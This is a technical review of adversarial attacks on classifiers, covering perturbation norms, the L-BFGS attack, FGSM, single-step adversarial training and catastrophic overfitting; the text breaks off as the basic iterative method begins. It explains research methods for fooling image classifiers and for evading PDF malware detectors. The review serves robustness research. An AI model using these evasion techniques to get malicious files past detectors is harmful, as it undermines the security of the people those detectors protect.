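# Adversarial attacks on differentiable and non-differentiable classifiers: FGSM, PGD, evolution strategies and perturbation budgets

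## Adversarial examples, perturbation norms and what the attacker can see (to 2014)

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. In an image, the change can be too faint for a person to notice, yet a classifier that labels the original photograph correctly labels the altered copy an ostrich. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original the perturbation, written δ. The attack takes place after training and does not change the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this "evasion" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, as opposed to poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training process.

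Some attackers want to get malware past a filter, but researchers mostly run attacks to measure how robust a classifier is. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain that robustness can be evaluated either by proving that no adversarial example exists within some distance of an input or by constructing one. A successful attack puts an upper limit on robustness, but a failed attack establishes much less because a better one might have worked.

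Many attacks compute δ from derivatives of the classifier's error. Others, including evolution strategies, try candidate values of δ and compare the results, so they can be used where derivatives are missing or useless.

### Scores, loss and the input gradient

An image classifier takes a vector x of n pixel values, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A 28×28 grey-scale image has n = 784, and a colour image has three values per pixel. The network turns x into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people treat as probabilities:

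$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest p. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), so the classifier predicts the first class.

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the prediction fits the correct class y. It is $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to y. The loss is zero when $p_y = 1$ and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls towards 0. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct. If a perturbation moves the logits to (1.4, 1.6, 0), the loss rises to 0.90 and the predicted label changes to the second class.

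Training lowers this loss by adjusting the weights while the images stay as they are. An attacker swaps the roles: the weights stay fixed and the pixels move. For this the attacker needs the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel. Backpropagation, the algorithm that already computes the derivatives for training, yields it by the chain rule. At the output, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit c is $p_c$, minus 1 if c is the correct class. In the example that makes (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). The algorithm carries these numbers backwards through the layers until it reaches the input:

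$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_c \left(p_c - \mathbf{1}[c=y]\right)\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}$$

If raising pixel i changes the three logits at rates of −1, 2 and 0, the loss's derivative with respect to that pixel is about 0.82, so raising the pixel by 0.01 adds roughly 0.008 to the loss. One forward and one backward pass produce all n derivatives. An attacker who could only evaluate the network would have to nudge the pixels one at a time, which would take at least n extra evaluations.

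The attacker wants to change the predicted label, and the loss is a proxy for that. With C classes, a loss below log 2 guarantees a correct prediction, because the correct class then has more than half the probability, and a loss above log C guarantees an error. Between those values, the prediction can be right or wrong. If the first of three classes is correct, probabilities of (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) give a loss of 0.80 and a correct prediction, while (0.48, 0.50, 0.02) give a lower loss, 0.73, and a wrong prediction.

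### Four measures of a perturbation

"Small" needs a definition, and the field mostly uses L-p norms. Take a perturbation of three pixels, δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0).

- L-infinity is the largest absolute change to any value: 0.04.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes: 0.07.
- L0 counts the changed values: 2. (It is not strictly a norm, since doubling δ leaves it the same, but the name has stuck.)

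For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once under L0 no matter how many of its three channels change, so readers need to check the counting rule before comparing L0 figures from different papers.

The measures can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders:

| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three-pixel example | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 2 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
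| All 784 pixels of a 28×28 image, by 0.1 each | 0.1 | 2.8 | 78.4 | 784 |

The single flipped pixel is ten times larger than the change spread over the whole image when measured by L-infinity, but 78 times smaller when measured by L1. A budget ε, the largest norm that δ may have, is therefore meaningful only with a stated norm and pixel scale. The scale matters because 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale is 25.5 on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files.

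The budget is one of two constraints. The altered image must also be an image, with every value between 0 and 1. The allowed set is the overlap of the two:

$$S = \{x+\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\} \cap [0,1]^n$$

For an original image with pixel values (0.50, 0.20, 0.99) and an L-infinity budget of 0.04, the first pixel may range from 0.46 to 0.54, the second from 0.16 to 0.24, and the third from 0.95 to 1, the maximum pixel value.

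### Two ways to pose the attack

Royer (2026), in *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks*, sets two optimisation problems side by side. One fixes the budget and looks for the most damage within it:

$$\max_{x' \in S} \; L(x', y)$$

The other fixes the damage and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes it:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n \text{ and the label changes}$$

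An exact solution to the minimum-norm problem determines whether an adversarial example exists at every budget. If the smallest label-changing δ has norm 0.03, then an adversarial example exists for every ε of 0.03 or more and for none below. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an exact L2 solution, ignoring the pixel range, for a linear two-class classifier, which computes f(x) = w·x + b and decides by the sign. The shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, so $\delta = -f(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$, with length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. Deep networks have curved boundaries and no such formula, so attackers approximate the solution. Solving the fixed-budget problem shows only whether each image has an adversarial example at one ε, but the share of images that have none is easy to compare across models.

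Both versions above are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label t, and so lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the choice of t, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. They describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of attacking every target and keeping the result closest to the original input.

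### What the attacker can see

Computing the input gradient assumes white-box access, in which the attacker has the whole model and can run backpropagation through it. NIST's definition of white-box access also includes the training data and hyperparameters, but computing the gradient requires only the architecture, the weights and any preprocessing that comes before them. NIST studies an assumption this favorable to the attacker because it tests a system against the worst case.

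Black-box access is the opposite extreme, where the attacker can submit inputs, called queries, and receive answers but knows little or nothing else. NIST notes that the answers may be labels or model confidences, which makes a large difference to an attack. Suppose a small trial perturbation lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.67 to 0.60. With score-based access, the attacker sees that drop, can work out the new loss, and knows the change helped. With hard-label access, the attacker sees only whether the class changed, and it stays the same until some trial crosses the boundary, so there is no slope to follow.

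An attacker with partial knowledge may know what kind of model the target is but not its weights. The attacker can then train a substitute on similar data and attack the substitute with white-box methods.

### Evading malware detectors, 2013

Two groups posed the two optimisation problems in the same year. The fixed-budget version came from computer security, where spam filters and malware detectors had faced adversaries for a decade. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) recounts that earlier work on evasion covered linear classifiers and "convex-inducing" ones, which split the input space into two regions, one of them convex. That work did not cover neural networks or most support vector machines (SVMs), which classify an input by a weighted comparison with training examples.

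*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes an attack on any classifier with a differentiable score. The classifier labels an input x malicious when its score g(x) is zero or more. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker minimises g(x) while keeping the distance from x⁰ within a limit $d_{\max}$. The attacker keeps lowering g after crossing the boundary because a defender could catch a sample just past it by moving the threshold slightly. Each iteration takes a fixed-length step against the gradient of g with respect to the input. If the step leaves the permitted region, the attacker moves the point back to the region's edge. The attack ends when the objective stops improving.

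They illustrated the method on MNIST handwritten digits, altering a "3" until a linear SVM classified it as a "7". The L1 budget allowed a total change of 5000 grey levels (about 19.6 on the 0-to-1 scale), made ten levels at a time over 500 steps.

The serious test was malware in PDF files. It used 500 malicious and 500 benign files, with counts of about 100 structural keywords as features. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one risks breaking the file, so the attack could only increase counts, and $d_{\max}$ was the number of keywords it could add. With the detectors set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of benign files, 5 to 10 added keywords were enough to evade the linear SVM almost every time. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the cap. SVMs with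 a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a similarity that decays with distance, took more added keywords to evade. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, treats these results as the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors are open to attack at test time.

Neural networks seemed much more robust, for a reason that turned out to matter a great deal later. For a network with one hidden layer, sigmoid units δₖ (not to be confused with the perturbation), output weights wₖ and input weights vₖᵢ, Biggio and colleagues derived

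$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k(1-\delta_k)\,v_{ki}$$

Here g is a sigmoid output between 0 and 1. When g is very close to 1, say 0.999, the factor g(1−g) is about 0.001 and the surface is nearly flat. For most malicious files, the descent stopped after a few rounds without finding an evasion, even though evasions existed. Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective that rewards resemblance to known benign files. They found that this "mimicry" term gave the search a direction where the gradient of g did not, and evasion of the neural networks rose markedly. For the linear SVM, the same term made the attack less efficient because it pulled the search off the most direct path.

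They also tested an attacker who could not see the model and instead trained a surrogate classifier on 100 samples labelled by querying the target. Without mimicry, this attacker's evasion rate was only slightly below the white-box rate. The results come from one small corpus and one way of describing a PDF, and the surrogate attacker still knew the features and the type of classifier.

### The L-BFGS attack on deep networks, 2013

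The minimum-norm version came from people studying deep learning, who were not thinking about malware at all. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know whether a network's output is stable in the immediate neighbourhood of an image, as most people assumed. They posed the targeted problem: find the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the classifier gives x + r the chosen label l and every pixel stays in [0, 1]. Since that is hard to solve directly, they replaced it with

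$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + L(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{such that } x+r \in [0,1]^n$$

The constant c weights the size of the perturbation against the goal of reaching label l. When c is close to 0, the search mostly ignores size and may end far from x, while a large c keeps it near x but stops it from reaching l. The attacker therefore solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the successful result closest to x. Szegedy and colleagues describe a search for the minimum c, but because c multiplies the size term, the closest success should come from the largest c that still works. Carlini and Wagner describe the search as one for the c that yields the nearest adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues solved each problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that keeps each variable within set limits and estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients to take better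 steps than plain gradient descent.

The attack worked on every network they studied, for every sample. AlexNet, then a leading classifier of ImageNet photographs, labelled all the adversarial examples they display "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. For MNIST, they define distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel; if the AlexNet figure uses the same measure, it is about 1.7 levels out of 255. They also fooled a car detector built on the features of a network with about a billion parameters.

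On MNIST, an average distortion of 0.058, or about 1.6 in L2 norm, raised a two-hidden-layer network's error on its training images from 0% to 100%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, five times that size, caused only 5% errors on the same network. The errors therefore came from the direction of the perturbation, and size alone explains very little. Plain softmax classifiers with no hidden layer also failed, at distortions between 0.062 and 0.14. The model that needed 0.14 was so heavily regularised that it misclassified 20% of clean test digits.

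More surprisingly, adversarial examples made for one network often fooled another, though the evidence is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. Across pairs of MNIST models, transferred examples caused error rates from 2% to 87%, with the highest between two linear classifiers that differed only in regularisation. In a stricter test, the researchers trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the data. Examples that only just fooled the first network transferred poorly, causing 5.9% errors on the second, against 2.4% for noise of similar size. Scaling the perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1 raised the error to 43%, while noise at 0.1 caused 2.7%.

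Szegedy and colleagues tentatively explained adversarial inputs as "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits but that lie close to nearly every real image, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. They also bounded how far each layer of AlexNet can stretch a difference between two inputs. Multiplying their bounds for the eight weight layers gives a factor of roughly 790,000. A large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, as they point out, though a small one would have ruled them out.

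The L-BFGS attack was too slow for routine use because every image required a series of full optimisations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later timed it on a laptop at more than 2 seconds per image for a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds for a larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step, needed 10 and 180 milliseconds on the same two networks. The team was promoting a rival attack of its own, but bias probably doesn't explain a gap of 200 times or more. The perturbations from L-BFGS were good, only slightly larger than those from the rival attack.

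Speed mattered most for defence. Szegedy and colleagues had mixed adversarial examples into training and reduced the test error of a small MNIST network to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone, but only when they also perturbed the hidden layers. This training needs new examples as the weights change. At 4 seconds per example, the time for a small convolutional network, one pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images would take close to three days. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give this computing time as the reason such training was not yet practical.

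### What a norm bound stands for

A bound on the L2 norm of a perturbation matters only as a proxy for the claim that the altered image still looks the same to people, so the right answer has not changed. For very small perturbations, this claim almost certainly holds. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that.

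Above that level, the norm becomes a worse stand-in for whether the image still shows the same thing. Brightening every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 has an L2 norm of up to 2.8, well above the 1.6 that defeated the two-layer network, yet any reader would still see the same digit. A perturbation can also stay within budget and change what the image shows. In the MNIST demonstration by Biggio and colleagues, plain descent left a "3" that only weakly resembled a "7". With the mimicry term switched on, the same L1 budget produced an image that looked like a blend of the two digits, and it is not obvious that "3" is still the right answer. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made their own perturbations two or three times larger and trained on the results, robustness fell, which they attributed to some digits having truly changed class.

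Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and use the standard L0, L2 and L-infinity metrics because earlier work did. Outside images, the bound may represent something other than visual similarity. An attacker evading a PDF detector needs the file to keep working but doesn't need it to look unchanged, and Biggio and colleagues use distance to reflect the attacker's effort. The sensible limit also varies among images. A change of 0.25 to every pixel would be obvious in a photograph, but MNIST pixels are close to being either ink or blank, so Goodfellow and colleagues could allow that change and still expect people to read the digits easily.

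## One gradient step: the fast gradient sign method (2014–2016)

Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM to replace the repeated optimisations of the L-BFGS attack with a single step, computed by treating the loss as a linear function of the pixels.

### Deriving the step

Let g be the input gradient at the original image x. For a small perturbation, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(x+\delta,\,y) \approx L(x,y) + g\cdot\delta$$

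The first term is fixed, so the attacker only has to make g·δ, the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ, as large as the budget allows.

Under an L-infinity budget, every pixel has its own allowance of ε, and moving one pixel takes nothing from the others. Each pixel should therefore move the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$$

In FGSM, the sign function returns +1, −1 or 0, so a pixel with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a huge derivative. Each pixel raises the loss by ε|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is its derivative, for a total of ε‖g‖₁.

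Under L2, the pixels share one budget. The product g·δ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the best perturbation points along the gradient. It is εg/‖g‖₂, and it gains ε‖g‖₂. Under L1, a change of a given size uses the same amount of the budget at any pixel, so the attacker should put the whole change into the pixel whose derivative has the largest absolute value, for a gain of ε‖g‖∞.

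In each case, the gain in the linearised loss is ε times the dual norm of g. The dual of the L-p norm is the L-q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L-infinity pairs with L1, and L2 with itself. By Hölder's inequality, |g·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ‖g‖_q, no other perturbation within the budget can increase the linearised loss more.

An attacker wants to raise the score of a linear model with weights (2, −1, 0.5), using ε = 0.1. The gradient of the score is the weight vector.

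| Budget | Best δ | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35 |
| L2 | (0.087, −0.044, 0.022) | 0.1 × √5.25 = 0.229 |
| L1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |

The L-infinity attack does better here only because its budget is looser. Its perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.17, well over the limit in the second row.

The formulas ignore the pixel range. For L-infinity, clipping the result to [0, 1] fixes this. Each pixel then sits at one end of its permitted interval, which is still the best answer to the linearised problem. Clipping the other two forms can leave part of the budget unused. An L1 attacker who has pushed the best pixel to its limit should move on to the next best, much as the 2013 attack on PDF detectors kept adding one keyword until it reached the cap.

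In the targeted version, the target label t replaces y and the sign flips:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big)$$

In the earlier example, increasing a pixel moves three logits at rates of −1, 2 and 0. If the second class is the target, the derivative of its loss is about −2.2, so subtracting the sign raises the pixel. Changing the label but still adding the sign pushes the image away from the target. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) mostly targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability. With ε = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, this single step cut the accuracy of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, from 78.4% to 30.8%.

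### The linear explanation

FGSM grew out of Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that the networks' extreme non-linearity created pockets of adversarial examples.

Their argument starts with a single linear unit, whose activation is w·x. A perturbation δ adds w·δ to it. If δ = ε sign(w), this added term is ε‖w‖₁, which equals εmn for n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. The term grows in proportion to n while the L-infinity norm of δ stays at ε, so with enough inputs, changes that are too small to notice add up to a large change in the output.

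Random noise of the same size shifts the activation much less because its effects across inputs mostly cancel. Suppose a unit has n = 784 inputs, all with weights of magnitude m = 0.05, and ε = 0.25. The aligned perturbation shifts the activation by εmn, or 9.8. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.25 at random, the typical shift is εm√n, or 0.35, which is 28 times smaller. This is consistent with the L-BFGS experiments, where Gaussian noise had little effect.

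Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers make them behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive inputs through unchanged, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Engineers also tune sigmoid networks to stay in the nearly straight part of the curve. If linearity explains adversarial examples, an attack that is optimal for a linear model should also work against these networks.

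On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate to 99.9% for a softmax classifier with no hidden layer and to 89.4% for a maxout network. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15%. The CIFAR-10 inputs were preprocessed and had a standard deviation of about 0.5.

Goodfellow and colleagues also found that as they moved an MNIST image along the FGSM direction, the logits changed almost linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This would be unlikely if adversarial examples occupied only tiny pockets of input space. An RBF network, which is highly nonlinear and responds only near learned centres, still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Averaging twelve maxout networks gave little protection,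 with a 91.1% error rate when the attack targeted the whole ensemble.

The linear view also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, one perturbation should push them all the same way. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. When the maxout network and the RBF network both did, they agreed 54.3% of the time. These results are good evidence that the models share a linear component, but not that it fully explains transfer.

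### Where the step is exact

For logistic regression with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). Since ζ always increases, raising the loss just means lowering y(w·x + b), a linear function. The gradient has the same signs at every point, so one step to the edge of the budget is the worst perturbation there is, for any ε:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L = \zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)\big)$$

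(Goodfellow and colleagues print this with y multiplying the whole bracket, which is correct only for y = 1.) Their logistic regression model, trained to tell a "3" from a "7", had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

Even for a linear softmax classifier, the fast gradient sign step may not be the worst perturbation within the budget ε when there are three or more classes. The input gradient points towards a mix of the wrong classes, weighted by their current probabilities, and moving towards just one of them might raise the loss more. The loss is still convex in the input x, so the step raises it by at least ε‖g‖₁, the increase predicted by the linear approximation, where g is the input gradient.

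Deep networks lack even that guarantee, because the gradient can change as the input changes. Suppose the loss rises at rate 1 as a pixel brightens by the first 0.02, then a ReLU switches on and the loss falls at rate 1. With ε = 0.1, FGSM uses only the initial slope and brightens the pixel by the full 0.1. This lowers the loss by 0.06, although stopping at 0.02 would have raised it.

Something similar happened on ImageNet, where the single-step attack by Kurakin and colleagues reduced the undefended Inception network's accuracy to 27.2% at ε = 4 but only to 29.5% at ε = 16. A larger budget cannot raise the true worst-case accuracy, because it permits every perturbation the smaller one does. Taking many small steps towards the same target class within ε = 16 reduced accuracy to 0.7%.

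### Does high dimension explain it?

Tanay and Griffin (2016) raise the main objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They accept that w·δ grows with the number of inputs, but point out that w·x does too. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, the ratio of w·δ to w·x stays constant, so extra dimensions give the attacker no advantage.

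To test this, they enlarged the MNIST digits from 28×28 to 200×200 by interpolation, added a little noise to both versions, and trained a linear SVM on each. Making the SVM misclassify 99% of the test digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size. Both amount to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the attack was no less visible on the larger images, even though they had 51 times as many pixels.

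They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100×100 pixels, with noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right-half pixels about equally. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest L-infinity change that reaches the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, the counterpart of the L2 formula from *DeepFool*. With a weight of 1 on each of the 5,000 right-half pixels, a white image scores 2,500 above the boundary, so each of those pixels must change by 0.5. This turns the right half grey, and people would also place that image between the classes.

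Tanay and Griffin propose instead that natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes well on that surface but be tilted so close to the surface that a small change moves any image across the boundary. They argue that strong adversarial examples in linear models result from overfitting and that regularisation reduces them.

The disagreement is about whether the score |f(x)| grows as fast as ‖w‖₁ as the number of inputs n increases. It does when the image and the weights are aligned, as with enlarged digits, where interpolation repeats each pixel and its weight. If the terms of w·x mostly cancel, the score grows only like √n, while the attack's effect grows like n.

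The closest thing to a reply is a theorem about this second case. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) study networks with random weights and input vectors of length √d, where d is the number of input values. The output typically has a magnitude of about 1, and a single gradient step of length about 1 changes its sign. Relative to the length of the input vector, that step shrinks as 1/√d, which is roughly 3.6% for 784 input values and 0.26% for a 224×224 colour image, ignoring constants. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for a broader class of networks.

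These theorems assume random weights, which trained networks do not have, so they do not refute Tanay and Griffin, but they show that the dimensionality argument can work in a network with a hidden layer. The claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples looks too strong, since the black-and-white problem is linear and high-dimensional but immune. The more modest claim, that networks are linear enough for one gradient step to reduce their accuracy severely, has held up well.

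### Training on FGSM examples

FGSM made adversarial training affordable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss after an FGSM step, recomputing the perturbation as the weights changed:

$$\tilde L = \tfrac12 L(x,y) + \tfrac12 L\big(x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g),\,y\big)$$

Adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error under FGSM on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%. A larger network averaged 0.78% error on clean digits with adversarial training, compared with 1.14% without it. Training with random noise of the same L-infinity size gave almost no protection, and error under FGSM stayed at 86% to 90%.

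Training on FGSM examples had a weakness from the start. The derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined, so gradient descent on the weights treats the perturbation as a constant. The weight updates therefore don't account for how changing the weights will alter the next attack, and they can weaken the attack instead of improving the network.

Kurakin and colleagues scaled the method up to ImageNet, training an Inception network on FGSM examples. The network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but its accuracy rose to 88.7% on images attacked by FGSM at ε = 8 out of 255. The researchers called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and a single step produces such a regular pattern that the network can learn to infer the label from it.

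They fixed this by building the training examples without the true label, stepping towards the least likely class instead. Accuracy was then 73.4% on attacked images and 77.3% on clean ones. They also drew ε at random for each image, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value. The 2014 MNIST network leaked too, but on only 79 of 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3, too few for anyone to have noticed.

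The attack's use of true labels may not fully explain label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack had no access to true labels, and treats it as a natural result of one-step training. In networks trained this way, a step along the gradient computed at the clean image could lower the loss, as in the ReLU example above.

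Even without the leak, the networks were still vulnerable to repeated small steps. The ImageNet model trained with least-likely-class steps had 74.5% accuracy against a single step at ε = 8, but 3.0% against repeated small steps within the same budget. An undefended network had 1.8% accuracy against the repeated steps. A 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, cites a finding that the apparent robustness from single-step training came mainly from gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients no longer lead to them.

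### Catastrophic overfitting and the random start

By 2020 most researchers had stopped using FGSM for training and used projected gradient descent (PGD) instead, which takes many small steps and needs several times more computation. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that FGSM training often works for a while, but then accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. They called this catastrophic overfitting.

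Their fix was to start from a random point within the budget:

1. Draw each component of δ uniformly from −ε to ε.
2. Compute the gradient at x + δ and add α times its sign, where α is the step size.
3. Clip δ back to the range from −ε to ε, then update the weights on x + δ.

They tested variants on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, using a PGD attack of 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Start | Step size α | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
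|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In the last row, a step of 2ε from anywhere inside the range overshoots the edge, so clipping always leaves every pixel at exactly ±ε, as plain FGSM does for every pixel with a non-zero gradient. With α = ε, only about half the pixels end up at the edge. Wong and colleagues suspect that a network trained only on these extremes overfits to them and never learns to handle the perturbations in between.

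They describe random-start FGSM as being as effective as PGD training, which slightly overstates the result. With the same tricks to speed up training, a PGD-trained network reached 50.69%, though training took 69 minutes instead of 12. Their best evidence that the robustness is real comes from small MNIST networks, where a solver can check every perturbation within ε = 0.1, so gradient masking cannot affect the result. The solver certified 96.8% of test digits for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

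*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) had already reported that a random start prevents label leaking and gradient masking in one-step training. Wong and colleagues warn that even with a random start, the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs can cause a collapse. They suggest monitoring PGD accuracy on a small batch and stopping when it falls. Early stopping prevented the collapse in the zero-start run, which reached 38.86% PGD accuracy.

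### Single-step training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since proposed a long list of remedies. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods with the same architecture, schedule and data, and attacked the results with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks. These are some of the CIFAR-10 scores at ε = 8/255, with the spread over three runs:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
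|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 s |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s |

N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a range wider than the perturbation budget. GradAlign penalises the network when input gradients at neighbouring points are misaligned. This targets the assumption behind FGSM but makes training almost as slow as with PGD. LIET, which Pan and Yao helped develop, is designed to remove label information from the attack.

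The large spread for the random start suggests that it still fails in some runs. Plain FGSM scores above zero only because the benchmark keeps each run's best checkpoint, judged by PGD accuracy on held-out images, so the scores don't reflect any later collapse. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. That is true of PGD without weight averaging, which scores 44.33%. But the fast methods used averaging, so PGD with averaging is the fairer comparison, and it still scores slightly higher than all of them on CIFAR-10.

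Other recent work looks for the cause. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that before the collapse, a few training images already have a lower loss after the attack step than before it. It proposes a penalty on these abnormal examples and reports that this eliminates catastrophic overfitting. In the benchmark, however, a version combined with N-FGSM scored 47.38% on CIFAR-10, no better than N-FGSM alone, and averaged 8.74% on the harder Tiny-ImageNet, with a spread of 11.65 points. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular response. On this view, the network overfits to the perturbation as a trigger, an explanation close to the one Kurakin and colleagues proposed for label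 leaking ten years earlier.

Pan (2026) made the most detailed measurements, in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, by saving the weights of a plain FGSM training run every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the single step had become useless as an attack. Even three-step PGD was misleading, since accuracy against it rose to 86% after the collapse.

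A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and found that the training loss varied by at most 7.5% while the network lost about 70% of its robustness. A loss that flat provides almost no gradient to move the weights back during training.

The proposed remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Adding the reset to a strong single-step method, which otherwise collapsed in half its CIFAR-10 runs, gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack and no collapses in four runs. Pan calculates that this result is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%, and three of the four runs never triggered a reset. The remedy also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights.

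## Repeated steps with projection: from the basic iterative method to PGD (2016–2020)

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image for its whole step, so it can go wrong wherever the slope changes along the way. To fix this, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the "basic iterative method", which takes a short step, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. The paper mainly tested whether adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone, and found that many did.

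### The basic iterative method

The attack starts from the original image and repeats a small FGSM step:

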